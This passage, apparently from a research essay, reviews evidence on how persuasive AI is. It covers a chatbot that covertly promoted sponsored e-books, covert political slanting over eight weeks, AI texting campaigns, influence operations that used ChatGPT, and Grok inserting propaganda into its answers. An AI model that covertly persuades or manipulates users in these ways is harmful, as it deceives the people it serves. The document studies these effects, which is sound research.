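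Disclosure seems to matter more in politics. Orchinik and Rand's warning roughly halved attitude change, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that persuasion also fell when a card shown before the chat revealed the chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions. A label had only a small effect. For that experiment, the researchers chose issues on which earlier chatbots had been persuasive, so the result may not apply where persuasion is already weak.

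*Just the Facts* found that the AI was not detectably less effective at reducing belief in conspiracy theories when participants knew it would try to persuade them. Their belief fell by 9.1 points on a 0–100 scale, an estimated difference of 1.8 points from the standard version. Readers choosing a book may similarly have found a recommendation useful even if someone had paid for it.

Few people in the e-book experiment reported noticing the persuasion. When the chatbot actively tried to persuade people, 22.3% reported bias, compared with 10.7% when it only placed sponsored books first. Those who noticed usually knew what the chatbot was promoting, since 80% of the books they named were sponsored. In the subtle condition, 14.6% reported bias, not clearly more than with simple placement.

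These figures probably understate how much people noticed. In the labelled condition, where participants were warned and shown labels, 60% still reported no bias. Some may have missed both the warning and the labels, but others may have thought that a clearly marked promotion did not count as bias. People in the unlabelled conditions could also have noticed an enthusiastic recommendation without calling it biased.

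### What the shoppers did after the debriefing

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, because people who had chosen under active persuasion were no more likely than others to give up their book. But it could equally be a sign of indifference, since most people in every condition took the dollar.

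The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment, identified the sponsored books and let everyone decide again. In each of the three persuasion conditions, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points. Under active persuasion, 26 people gave up a book they had kept and 5 reclaimed one they had given up. The drop was just as large in the labelled condition, so people apparently learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels.

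This second decision served an ethical purpose as well as a scientific one, because it determined what participants received. Anyone who felt manipulated into keeping a book could take the money, but they could not choose another book, so the remedy was only partial. After collecting the data, the researchers discovered that they could not deliver the e-books and paid people the retail price of their chosen title instead. Because this happened after people had chosen, it could not have influenced their choices.

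In the eight-week study, a debriefing could not have reversed the persuasion as easily. Someone can give up a book in seconds, but may not be able to tell which of their opinions on an economic policy came from the chatbot. Researchers could help by giving each participant a record of the slanted answers and the arguments those answers left out.

### Why shoppers moved further than voters

Comparing 61% with 1 percentage point exaggerates the difference between shopping and politics, because many shoppers would have chosen a sponsored book anyway. Active persuasion added 34.4 points over simple placement. The subtle condition, which is a closer match for the political chatbot, had an effect of 13.8 points, so there is still a large gap to explain.

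The best-supported explanation for the gap is that every shopper received the persuasion. Each request to the bookshop chatbot produced a sponsored book, while the political chatbot had to wait for the right subject to come up. When Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla guaranteed a political conversation, the effect was 21 points, between the effects of subtle and active persuasion in the bookshop. Politics is therefore not always harder to influence than shopping. But neither experiment varied how often people received covert arguments, so the data can't show how much of the gap this explains.

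The evidence mostly suggests that choices are not generally easier to influence than attitudes, since the effects on petition signing in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* were as large as many effects on political attitudes. But a choice may be easier to influence when it doesn't depend on an existing opinion. The bookshop chatbot could recommend a title that the reader had never considered, while the political chatbot had to argue against something its user already believed. The number of people who gave up their book for a dollar suggests that many had no strong preference, but neither experiment tested whether weaker preferences made people easier to persuade.

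The bookseller also controlled how the alternatives were described. It could make four of the five books sound dull, and the researchers had asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. The association between caveats and sponsored choices supports this explanation but does not prove it. A political chatbot lacks this control over an eight-week period because its users can read the news and talk to friends.

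Finally, the shoppers chose while the recommendation was still on the screen, so its influence had no time to fade. Real purchases often happen this way. But nobody had to pay for the book, which is less realistic. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the costs people weigh in real purchases, and that the results may not extend to expensive goods or financial products.

Researchers could separate these explanations by swapping parts of the two designs. They could build a general assistant that promotes certain books only when users ask for something to read, and measure what they choose over eight weeks. If the effect nearly disappeared, having few opportunities to persuade would explain much of the political result. If it stayed large, the difference would more likely come from how firmly people hold their political views.

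## Randomized outreach when most people do not reply

Every shopper in the e-book experiment received recommendations, but most voters who get a text from a campaign never answer it. To include people who don't reply, researchers can randomize who on a contact list is invited to talk to an AI, then measure the opinions or behaviour of everyone on the list. A campaign, charity or public body can do this openly, with an AI that identifies itself and states which side it is on.

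### Randomizing the invitation

Suppose a city council wants residents to support a new recycling scheme. It randomly picks half of the phone numbers on its contact list and texts those residents an invitation to ask an AI assistant about the scheme. A month later, a survey firm asks people in both halves what they think of the scheme. The council could also check its own records to see who ordered a recycling bin, which wouldn't depend on people answering a survey. When it compares the two halves, the council has to include the residents who ignored the text, because those who replied were probably more interested in recycling to begin with.

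Campaigns already have the technology to text voters with AI. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that the company Convos trains an AI agent on a candidate's biography and policies, then sends voters "starter texts". Convos encourages campaigns to disclose the AI in that first message. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a person usually writes the first text and the AI takes over when someone replies. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose a virtual assistant in the first message.

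This design avoids most of the deception in the Zurich experiment. Recipients know that an AI is contacting them and can ignore it, and people can give informed consent to the survey. They don't know that the council chose them at random or that the survey is related to the text. A participating university would still need to submit the study for ethical review. Because recipients know they are dealing with an AI, the design does not measure how persuasive a hidden AI would be.

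### Take-up and the intention-to-treat effect

Take-up is the share of people offered or sent a persuasion attempt who engage with it. If 2% of residents talk to the council's AI, and the conversation raises their support by 10 points on a 0–100 scale, the average effect across everyone texted, called the intention-to-treat effect, is 2% of 10, or 0.2 points.

Researchers see only the 0.2 and have to work backwards. Dividing it by the take-up (0.2 ÷ 0.02) gives 10 points, the estimated effect on those who engaged. This calculation rests on several assumptions:

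- the council assigned people at random, and the survey reaches both halves equally well;
- nobody in the half left alone talks to the AI;
- the invitation has no effect on people who don't engage;
- people who talk to the AI don't influence those in the other half.

If some people in the second half find the AI anyway, researchers can divide by the difference in take-up between the halves. The assumption about people who don't engage is harder to defend, because many of them will have read the text. With 2% take-up, the division multiplies any error in the overall effect by 50. If the text irritated people who didn't engage enough to lower their support by 0.1 points, the overall effect would fall from 0.2 points to about 0.1, and the estimate for those who engaged would fall from 10 points to about 5.

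Such irritation is plausible. One voter in Cleveland told NPR that political texts, sometimes five a day, made her "super, super annoyed". *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine being contacted by either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot from a campaign they disagreed with. It reports penalties for attempting to persuade and for using AI, though people may react differently to a real text than to an imagined one. The council could reduce this problem by sending the other half a similar text without the offer of a conversation, so that the comparison isolates the effect of the offer.

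One group's treatment can affect the other group even when both contain the same people. In the hospital trial in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers gave patients free access to a chatbot before some appointments. They randomized appointments rather than patients, so someone could have access before one visit and not the next. The access links expired after each visit, but patients could still remember what the chatbot had told them.

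### How many people a trial needs

Low take-up makes the overall effect very small. The table shows how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, assuming a standard deviation of 30 points and a 10-point effect on those who engage at every level of take-up.

| Take-up | Intention-to-treat effect (0–100 scale) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
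| 100% | 10 points | 140 |
| 17% | 1.7 points | 4,900 |
| 2% | 0.2 points | 353,000 |
| 0.9% | 0.09 points | 1.7 million |

If take-up falls from 100% to 2%, the average effect across everyone contacted becomes 50 times smaller and the required sample 2,500 times larger. Even with 353,000 people per group, the estimated effect on those who engaged would be imprecise, at 10 points give or take 7. Asking for opinions beforehand would reduce the number needed to about 127,000 per group if earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8, but that is still far more people than most researchers could afford to survey.

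It would be cheaper to text everyone and randomize only the people who reply. Half of them would discuss the recycling scheme with the AI, and the other half would discuss something unrelated, such as library opening hours. Because everyone in this comparison has replied, the council would need only about 280 repliers, or about 14,000 texts at a 2% reply rate. It would need more if some repliers skipped the later survey. The first text would have to be the same for everyone, since different invitations would attract different people. This design measures the effect of the conversation well but does not measure any effect of the text on people who ignore it.

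### The persuasion rate

Studies also differ in how many people already agreed with the message, which limits how many there were left to persuade. In *Persuasion: Empirical Evidence* (2010), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow adjusted for this with a persuasion rate, which estimates the share of people who changed their answer or behaviour among those who received the message and would not otherwise have done what it asked:

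persuasion rate = (difference in the share who say yes ÷ difference in the share reached) ÷ share who would have said no without the message

Suppose 40% of the residents the council did not text answer yes when asked whether they support the recycling scheme, compared with 40.2% of those it texted. With 2% take-up, the difference among those reached is 0.2 ÷ 0.02, or 10 percentage points. Since 60% of people were not already supporters, the persuasion rate is 10 ÷ 60, or about 17%.

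In the e-book experiment, active promotion reached everyone in its group and raised the share choosing a sponsored book from 26.8% to 61.2%, so the persuasion rate is 34.4 ÷ 73.2, or 47%.

The rate is useful for comparing messages, but it leaves out how many people each one reached. The council's AI persuaded about one in six of the available residents it talked to, but changed the answers of only one in 500 people texted. The formula also assumes that the message turns nobody against the scheme. If some supporters do turn against it, they cancel out some of the people the message won over.

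### How many people answer an AI

In the 2026 US midterms, one campaign got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted with AI text messages. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports this figure without naming the campaign, citing CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). The figure is the campaign's own count rather than a trial result. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, though they may not have been paying attention for the whole time between the first and last text.

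Response was also low when Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering a dollar for a chat about politics with an AI. Of about 8,000 people, 73 sent at least two messages and another 29 sent just one. These counts don't show how many people were willing to discuss politics with an AI, because many of the others may have barely noticed the advertisement while scrolling.

Other campaigns report similar rates. Before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, the group Defend Our Courts used a Convos chatbot that introduced itself as a virtual assistant and supported candidate Chris Taylor. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that it had texted more than 1.1 million voters it identified as undecided and that over 10,000 had responded. The trade site CMOtech reports a 2% response rate for a campaign that used software from aKillion and Subtext.

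| Outreach | Contacted | Engaged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI texts from an unnamed midterm campaign | not reported | not reported | 1.7% |
| AI texts in the Wisconsin court election | over 1.1 million people | over 10,000 | about 0.9% |
| AI texts using aKillion and Subtext | nearly 71,000 texts | about 1,400 | 2% |
| AI texts sent by Vector Political | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 | about 1% |
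| Meta advertisement offering $1 | 8,253 people | 73 | 0.9% |
| Chatbot access before a hospital visit | 5,828 visits | 998 | 17.1% |

Vector Political, a texting firm, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond, which is hard to reconcile with the firm's own totals. It may send several texts to each person, or count a conversation only when someone does more than reply "stop". Reply rates are hard to compare unless campaigns define how they count texts and conversations. People who reply may also not encounter any attempt to persuade them. CBS News reports that the AI agents record what voters care about and only sometimes try to change their minds.

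Take-up was much higher in the hospital, probably because patients had a consultation coming up and a reason to ask questions. Even so, patients used the chatbot before fewer than one in five visits. Younger patients, men, employed people and first-time visitors were more likely to use it. An effect found among people who engage may therefore not hold for the rest, even if an organization gets them to engage too.

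### The cost of a persuaded voter

The 2025 framework by Chen and colleagues estimates the cost of both reaching people and persuading them. It starts from two survey experiments. In the first, run in December 2024, 5,198 people either watched an unrelated video, watched a three-minute video of a teacher supporting lower college fees for illegal immigrants, or discussed the subject with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chatbot moved people by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the teacher's video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20.

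A second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on immigration, the minimum wage and transgender people's access to restrooms. The chatbot again had no advantage. The advertisements were slightly more persuasive, by 0.06 points on the five-point scale, and both turned about the same share of people into supporters.

The researchers then estimated what each method would cost outside a survey. For the chatbot, they tried three ways of finding people to talk to and assumed every conversation would raise support by 5 percentage points, roughly the effect in the first experiment after five weeks. For a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip, they assumed only 1% of that effect.

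| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, with paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Simon cites a later journal version with nearly the same range, $48 to $75. Chatbots look cheaper in these figures because of the 1% assumption, which was the lowest answer in the researchers' survey of specialists. At the median answer of 14%, the YouTube advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. It would be cheaper than every chatbot option as long as more than about 2% of the survey effect survived.

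Chen and colleagues made this choice because field experiments on campaigning often find minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. But they made no similar reduction for the chatbot, although their transcripts showed that Prolific participants were more willing to engage with it than Meta users were. They acknowledge that this could overstate the chatbot's effect. They also used a price of $50 per thousand views, based on practitioners' experience in the 2024 election. Google's figures of $2.70 to $8.10 would lower the cost per persuaded voter to between $5 and $16, even with the 1% assumption.

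The $53 figure also favors the chatbot because it is calculated as if people who sent a single message experienced the full effect, while participants in the survey experiments typically sent four. Counting only the 73 Meta users who sent at least two messages raises the cost to about $73.

Reaching many people is a separate problem. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the US, enough for 5,500 extra votes if every one of them talked to the chatbot. The researchers estimate that showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would produce about 57,000 votes, and that a month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and produce 21,000. If 0.9% of people shown the Meta advertisement talk to the chatbot and it moves them by 5 points, the average effect per person shown the advertisement is 0.044 percentage points, compared with 0.05 for YouTube. The chatbot's much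 larger effect on each person it talks to nearly makes up for how few people talk to it, though only under the researchers' assumptions.

The framework is more useful than its dollar figures because it shows which quantities a campaign would have to know. The least certain is how much of a survey effect carries over to ordinary life, which a randomized trial could measure directly.

### What newer models and lower prices change

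Newer models are more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, chatbots raised support for the same college-fee policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with about 13 for the 2025 chatbot. If the lasting effect grew in the same proportion, from 5 points to nearly 8, the cost per persuaded voter would fall from $48–$74 to $31–$47. Assuming proportional growth is a large assumption, because the 2026 experiments measured opinions only immediately after the conversation.

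Cheaper models would barely reduce the cost of persuading a voter. Chen and colleagues spent about five cents per conversation on running the chatbot, or 1% to 2% of the total. Nearly all the money went on finding people and paying them to talk. At one persuaded voter for every 20 conversations, a free model would save $1 per persuaded voter, and a model ten times as expensive would add $9.

Text messages could lower that cost. With a reply rate of 1.7% and a lasting effect of 5 points, a campaign would need to send about 1,200 texts to persuade one voter. At an illustrative price of three cents per text, that would cost $35, or $66 at Wisconsin's reply rate. Both figures again assume that people who answer a text are as persuadable as paid volunteers who have agreed to a conversation.

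Simon argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. Tadepalli similarly writes that AIs can win a debate but "can't make you listen". The overall effect is the product of take-up and persuasiveness, so doubling either one doubles the result, but take-up has much more room to grow. In Chen, Kalla and Le's second experiment, average effects ranged from 11.8 percentage points for the least persuasive model, Grok 4, to 18.7 for the most persuasive, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Switching from the weakest to the strongest would increase the overall effect by about 60%. Raising take-up from 1% to the hospital's 17% would multiply it by 17, provided the additional people were as easy to persuade.

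People might also start the conversation themselves. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,892 people, weighted to represent registered voters, in which 15% said they were likely to use an AI chatbot to learn about candidates. That is many times the share who answer a campaign's texts, but the campaign wouldn't control the chatbot. Getting people to use it is a much smaller obstacle for the company that does.

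### What trials have found

No campaign appears to have published a randomized trial of AI texting that measured everyone it contacted. Texting companies publish response figures instead. According to CMOtech, nearly 14% of the people who engaged with the aKillion and Subtext campaign became donors, making 115 contributions. But 14% of the 1,400 people who replied would be almost 200 donors, which is more than the number of contributions, so the companies must have defined engagement more narrowly than replying. The campaign also had no control group, so some donors might have given after an ordinary text or without any text.

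In one completed trial of a related use of AI, the political scientist Semra Sevi and colleagues invited nearly 2,900 American voters under 35 with no party affiliation to use a chatbot that explained where the parties stood on issues they cared about. Macdonald (2026) reports large effects on their knowledge. This is encouraging for efforts to inform the public, but people can learn a party's position without moving towards it.

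Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) used AI to warn registered voters about false election claims before they encountered them. The warnings were either articles or chatbot conversations. The study surveyed 5,432 people shortly before the 2024 US election and 4,385 in the week after it. They report that minimal engagement with the material weakened the intention-to-treat effects. These participants had already agreed to take a survey, so the problem would probably be worse among people who had only received a text.

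In the Wisconsin campaign, Defend Our Courts could have measured turnout without surveying anyone, because US public records show whether someone voted, though not for whom. If it had texted a random half of its 1.1 million voters, it could have reliably detected an overall effect of about 0.27 percentage points. But fewer than 1% replied, so to produce an effect that large, the conversations would have had to raise turnout among repliers by about 29 points, which is implausible. If it had instead texted everyone and randomly varied what the AI discussed with the 10,000 who replied, it could have detected an effect of about 3 points among them.

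## Elections, influence campaigns and platform records

Campaigns and governments use AI on the public without randomizing anything, but they leave records such as advertising budgets, election results and banned accounts. Two weeks after the US midterm elections of November 2026, Tadepalli used such records to argue that AI persuasion is missing from the real world. Tadepalli starts from experiments like the one by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI out-persuaded the debaters and canvassers they recruited. If that ability carried over to ordinary life, the party that spent more on AI advertising should have gained from it, and covert foreign campaigns should be winning large audiences, but Tadepalli finds neither. The claim covers only direct communication of information and opinions, not, for example, an AI that controls which posts a platform recommends.

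### Advertising in the midterms

Campaigns spent at least $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 election cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads, and their party lost heavily. James Talarico, one of the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes (fabricated footage or recordings of real people), won the Senate race in Texas. After their party's losses, Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use AI (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*).

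The results can't show what effect the ads had, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without them. Talarico, for example, might have won by more. Parties also tend to spend most where they are in trouble, so heavy spending can coincide with poor results even if every ad works.

The spending figures are uncertain. Researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project find AI ads by following news reports and searching for AI disclaimers and visuals, according to *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). By early September they had identified 164 ads and just under $80 million of spending, which they call an undercount. More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. These methods can easily miss a polished ad without a label, but may catch a crude deepfake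 because it made the news. If crude ads are less persuasive, the counted ads are a poor sample of all AI ads. Estimates of the Republican share also differ, and Amos (2026) puts it at about 80% by mid-October in *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*.

A more basic problem is that "AI-generated" only describes how a campaign made its ad. The viewer still watches a short video and cannot object or ask for evidence, whereas the experimental results that worry people come from conversations lasting several minutes. An AI-generated ad probably persuades about as little as any other ad. For six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, Allcott and colleagues removed political ads from the feeds of a random share of about 63,000 Facebook and Instagram users who had joined a study. They detected no effect on turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates. The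 lack of a visible effect in 2026 is therefore normal for political advertising and is weak evidence about how well chatbots persuade. Some campaigns did use chatbots by text message, but very few voters replied.

### What polling errors can reveal

Tadepalli finds the polling evidence most compelling. If AI ads had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

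However, this test can detect only persuasion that happened after pollsters finished interviewing. If an ad won over a voter in September, an October poll would have included that voter's new preference and so matched the result. Rogelberg had already reported $137 million of spending by 21 October, so nearly three-quarters of the known total came at least two weeks before the vote.

Polls also miss for reasons unrelated to persuasion. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, calculates that Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points across individual races, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998. Morris, who runs a poll, blames most of this on likely-voter models, which pollsters use to estimate which respondents will turn out. The models that relied most on past voting seem to have been the most wrong. Among respondents to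 Morris's poll who said in September and October that they would definitely vote, Democrats led by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14.

If this is right, little is left for late persuasion to explain. The small remaining difference is in the opposite direction, since Republicans did about a point better than those definite voters had indicated. It is well within the margin of error, so it isn't evidence that the ads worked either.

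Kellner (2026), in *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, attributes about half of the error to an unexpectedly large swing among voters under 30, who favoured Democrats by 41 points. A polling error combines sampling mistakes with everything that happened late in a campaign, so the effect of AI can't be isolated from the total. Using the swing as evidence of AI persuasion, because young people are also the heaviest users of chatbots, would therefore be as weak as Tadepalli's argument against it.

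A real effect might also have been too small to notice. The most cautious estimate by Chen and colleagues put the cost of YouTube advertising at $100 per persuaded voter. If spending split 90 to 10 between the parties, as the number of ads did, Republicans spent about $150 million more than Democrats. At that price, the difference would persuade 1.5 million voters, or 1.3% of an electorate of 115 million. If all of them switched parties, the gap between the parties would change by 2.6 points, slightly less than the usual polling error. This estimate is generous because it treats each of the 3 billion views as reaching a new person. The midterm results make it very unlikely that AI ads can move an election by ten points in favor of whoever pays for them, but few researchers had predicted an effect that large.

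### How far influence operations reach

Covert influence operations try to shape public opinion while hiding who runs them. Tadepalli calls those that used ChatGPT "hilariously" ineffective, based on OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). None of the five operations in that report rated above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

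Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, published the scale in 2020. It records how far an operation's material travels:

| Category | How far the material travels |
|---|---|
| 1 | It stays within one community on one platform |
| 2 | It spreads to other communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading on any |
| 3 | It spreads among several communities on several platforms |
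| 4 | Mainstream media repeat it |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

More recent operations have done better. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation and an Iranian one. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 and the Iranian one 4, while few earlier operations had scored above 2. These ratings undermine the claim that such operations never reach real audiences.

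The Russian group ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented leader called Mia Clark. It mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation. It also released a fake recording in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. The operators also claimed to have emailed schools in Lima, posing as the regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned the nationalist Stepan Bandera. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press.

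The high rating is nevertheless weak evidence about AI's persuasiveness. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They did use it for some fake leaked documents and audio scripts. But Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published research came from local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their internal reports are a poor guide to their influence.

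AI contributed more directly to the Iranian operation. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the US and Iran, and to draft emails offering them to editors under seven invented names. Roughly a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. Most were small or medium-sized, but one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which got few likes or replies. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2.

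So the same operators, using the same AI tool, reached very different audiences through different channels. The comparison is imperfect because articles and comments are different kinds of writing, but it fits a wider pattern. Across the 30 covert operations that OpenAI has exposed, those that placed material in real media outlets tended to spread further than those that relied on fake accounts. Nimmo made a similar point in 2024 in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, saying that AI helps operators write more and translate better but doesn't solve their main problem, which is getting the material in front of people.

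The clearest case of persuasion here may be the editors, who read a pitch and agreed to publish the article. But to estimate AI's contribution, a researcher would need to know how many editors refused and how many would have accepted a pitch written without AI.

### Why reach is not persuasion

A high rating on the Breakout Scale means that many people, or prominent ones, probably encountered an operation's claims, but it does not show that they believed them. A government denial raises an operation's apparent impact, but many people may first hear the claim from the denial, which tells them it is false. An operation with a low rating could still matter, for example by convincing a few officials in a private conversation.

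Researchers can measure belief separately by surveying people who did and did not see the material. Eady and colleagues did this in a 2023 study of the Russian accounts that targeted Twitter users before the 2016 US election. They surveyed about 1,500 Americans more than once and linked their answers to the posts they could have seen. Although the posts had many views, 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and this small audience was already partisan. Exposure had no meaningful relationship with changes in attitudes or voting. Those accounts did not use modern chatbots, but researchers could study the readers of AI-written material in the same way.

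The operations that OpenAI finds may not be typical either. They may be weaker than the hidden ones, because careless operators are easier to catch and OpenAI has little chance of seeing anyone who runs an open model on their own computers. But success can also expose an operation, because widely shared claims attract fact-checkers and journalists, so the bias could go in either direction. Effort does not reliably predict success. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate fake institute, complete with an index ranking countries by "sovereignty", that apparently reached relatively small audiences. OpenAI is rating operations that used its own product, so its ratings need outside checks.

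Tadepalli also says, from personal observation, that many bot accounts are visible on social media and none seems to change anyone's mind. This is the weakest part of the argument, since an effective covert account would not look like a bot. During the Zurich experiment, AI accounts received deltas (awarded for changing a user's view) for months from users who thought they were talking to people.

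In October 2026, the research organization Forethought published a more cautious assessment by Linch, who places AI's persuasive ability somewhere between that of a median person and a median professional, such as a salesperson. The estimate includes building relationships, holding people's attention and inventing ideologies, as well as debate. Linch accepts that AI beats experts in narrow experiments but gives more weight to how little influence it appears to have in the world. Linch also stresses that the question of how persuasive AI is remains surprisingly hard to answer.

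The two assessments measure partly different things. Influence depends on how many people listen as well as on persuasive ability, so Tadepalli could be right about AI's influence even if the experiments measured its ability correctly. Linch combines influence and ability in a single estimate, which makes it hard to say what evidence would change it. Both assessments also rely on an impression that little persuasion is happening, which leaves out any persuasion that goes unnoticed. The apparent lack of persuasion is good evidence against dramatic effects, such as millions of people suddenly adopting the views of a popular chatbot, but weak evidence against shifts of a point or two.

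### Natural experiments

To find shifts that small without assigning anyone to a group, researchers can look for a natural experiment, in which an outside event exposes some people to an influence and not others, for reasons unrelated to their opinions. This gives them a better comparison than one between parties.

One source of such events is a product that reaches some places before others. Researchers compare how opinion changes in the two groups of places, assuming it would have moved in parallel without the product. They can partly check this assumption by looking at trends before the launch. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan compared American towns where cable companies had added the conservative channel by 2000 with towns where they had not. The Republican vote share grew by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with the channel. They estimated that the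 channel had persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide because different audience measures gave very different numbers of viewers, a problem researchers would also face with chatbots.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond applied the design to AI in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). A company gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant in stages, and those who had it solved 15% more problems per hour. An employer can decide who gets a tool and when, but public chatbots usually reach a whole country at once. In 2023, Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU almost four months later than in the US and Britain, but most Europeans could already use ChatGPT, so the delay made little difference to whether they could talk to an AI.

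A ban or an outage reverses the comparison, because some people lose access while others keep it. Action by Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there for most of April 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, and they made more use of tools for getting around the block. The comparison assumes that nothing else affected only Italian programmers during those days.

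This works for programming because programmers' output falls within hours of losing a tool. Opinions that a chatbot has shaped over months probably would not revert during a short outage. Four weeks may also be too short to detect an effect as small as the 1 percentage point shift that covert persuasion produced in eight weeks. People who lose a chatbot also lose its help with things unrelated to politics, such as recipes and translation, so a change in opinion could have several causes.

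Sudden changes in a model's behaviour come closer to isolating persuasion, since people keep using the same product while its answers change. Researchers can compare users' opinions before and after the change with those of people who use a different chatbot. They must assume that nothing else affected only one group at that time, and that users did not leave because of the change. De Freitas and colleagues studied one such change at Replika, an AI companion app that removed erotic role play in February 2023. Many users felt that their companion had become someone else, and some described mourning it. The study shows that researchers can detect users' reactions to an update, although it measured attachment rather than political opinion.

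In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. The episode suits a natural experiment because researchers know roughly when the behaviour began and ended, and many of Grok's answers are public. But users noticed and mocked the answers within hours, so a study would measure how people respond to clumsy propaganda that has already been exposed. Natural experiments of this kind generally face this problem, because a change large enough for researchers to detect is often large enough for users to notice. Subtler changes may be detectable only in the company's records.

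### Donated chat logs

Every design so far leaves out what people and chatbots said to each other. Users can supply this by donating their chat records. ChatGPT lets people download their conversations, and European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. Researchers could recruit a panel, survey its members several times, and ask them for the conversations they had between surveys. Participants can give informed consent, and researchers don't have to deceive them or alter what the chatbot says.

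Researchers can compare how opinions change in people who discussed a subject with a chatbot and in similar people who did not. The difference measures the chatbot's effect only if nothing else led people both to raise the subject and to change their minds. This is often doubtful, because someone already coming to favour a party may ask a chatbot about that party's policies.

Studies of news have used the same design with browsing histories. *No Polarization from Partisan News*, by Wojcieszak and colleagues, combined two-wave surveys of about 1,200 Americans with a year of their web browsing, about 38 million visits. Exposure to partisan news did not make people more polarized. Political and partisan news made up less than 2% of their online activity, a share they could hardly have reported accurately from memory. Chat logs could similarly show how often people discuss politics with AI, which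 matters greatly for interpreting the eight-week experiment.

Researchers have collected logs of people's conversations with AI but seldom linked them to repeated surveys. *WildChat* (2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record and publish their conversations, and gathered about a million of them. Without surveys of the same people, researchers can see what the chatbot argued but not whether anyone agreed. People who agree to publish their chats may also use AI differently from others, for example by avoiding sensitive subjects. If they can choose which conversations to share, they may leave out the ones that influenced them most.

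Randomness in language models' answers could strengthen this design. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so two people who ask the same question can receive answers that lean in different directions. If many panel members asked a chatbot about the same ballot measure, researchers could compare those who happened to get a favourable answer with those who got an unfavourable one. This chance variation would partly substitute for random assignment, but not if the chatbot adapted its answers to what it remembered about each person. Later replies depend on what the user says, so researchers would have to rely on first answers. They would also need a very large panel to find enough people asking nearly the same question.

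### Experiments run with a platform

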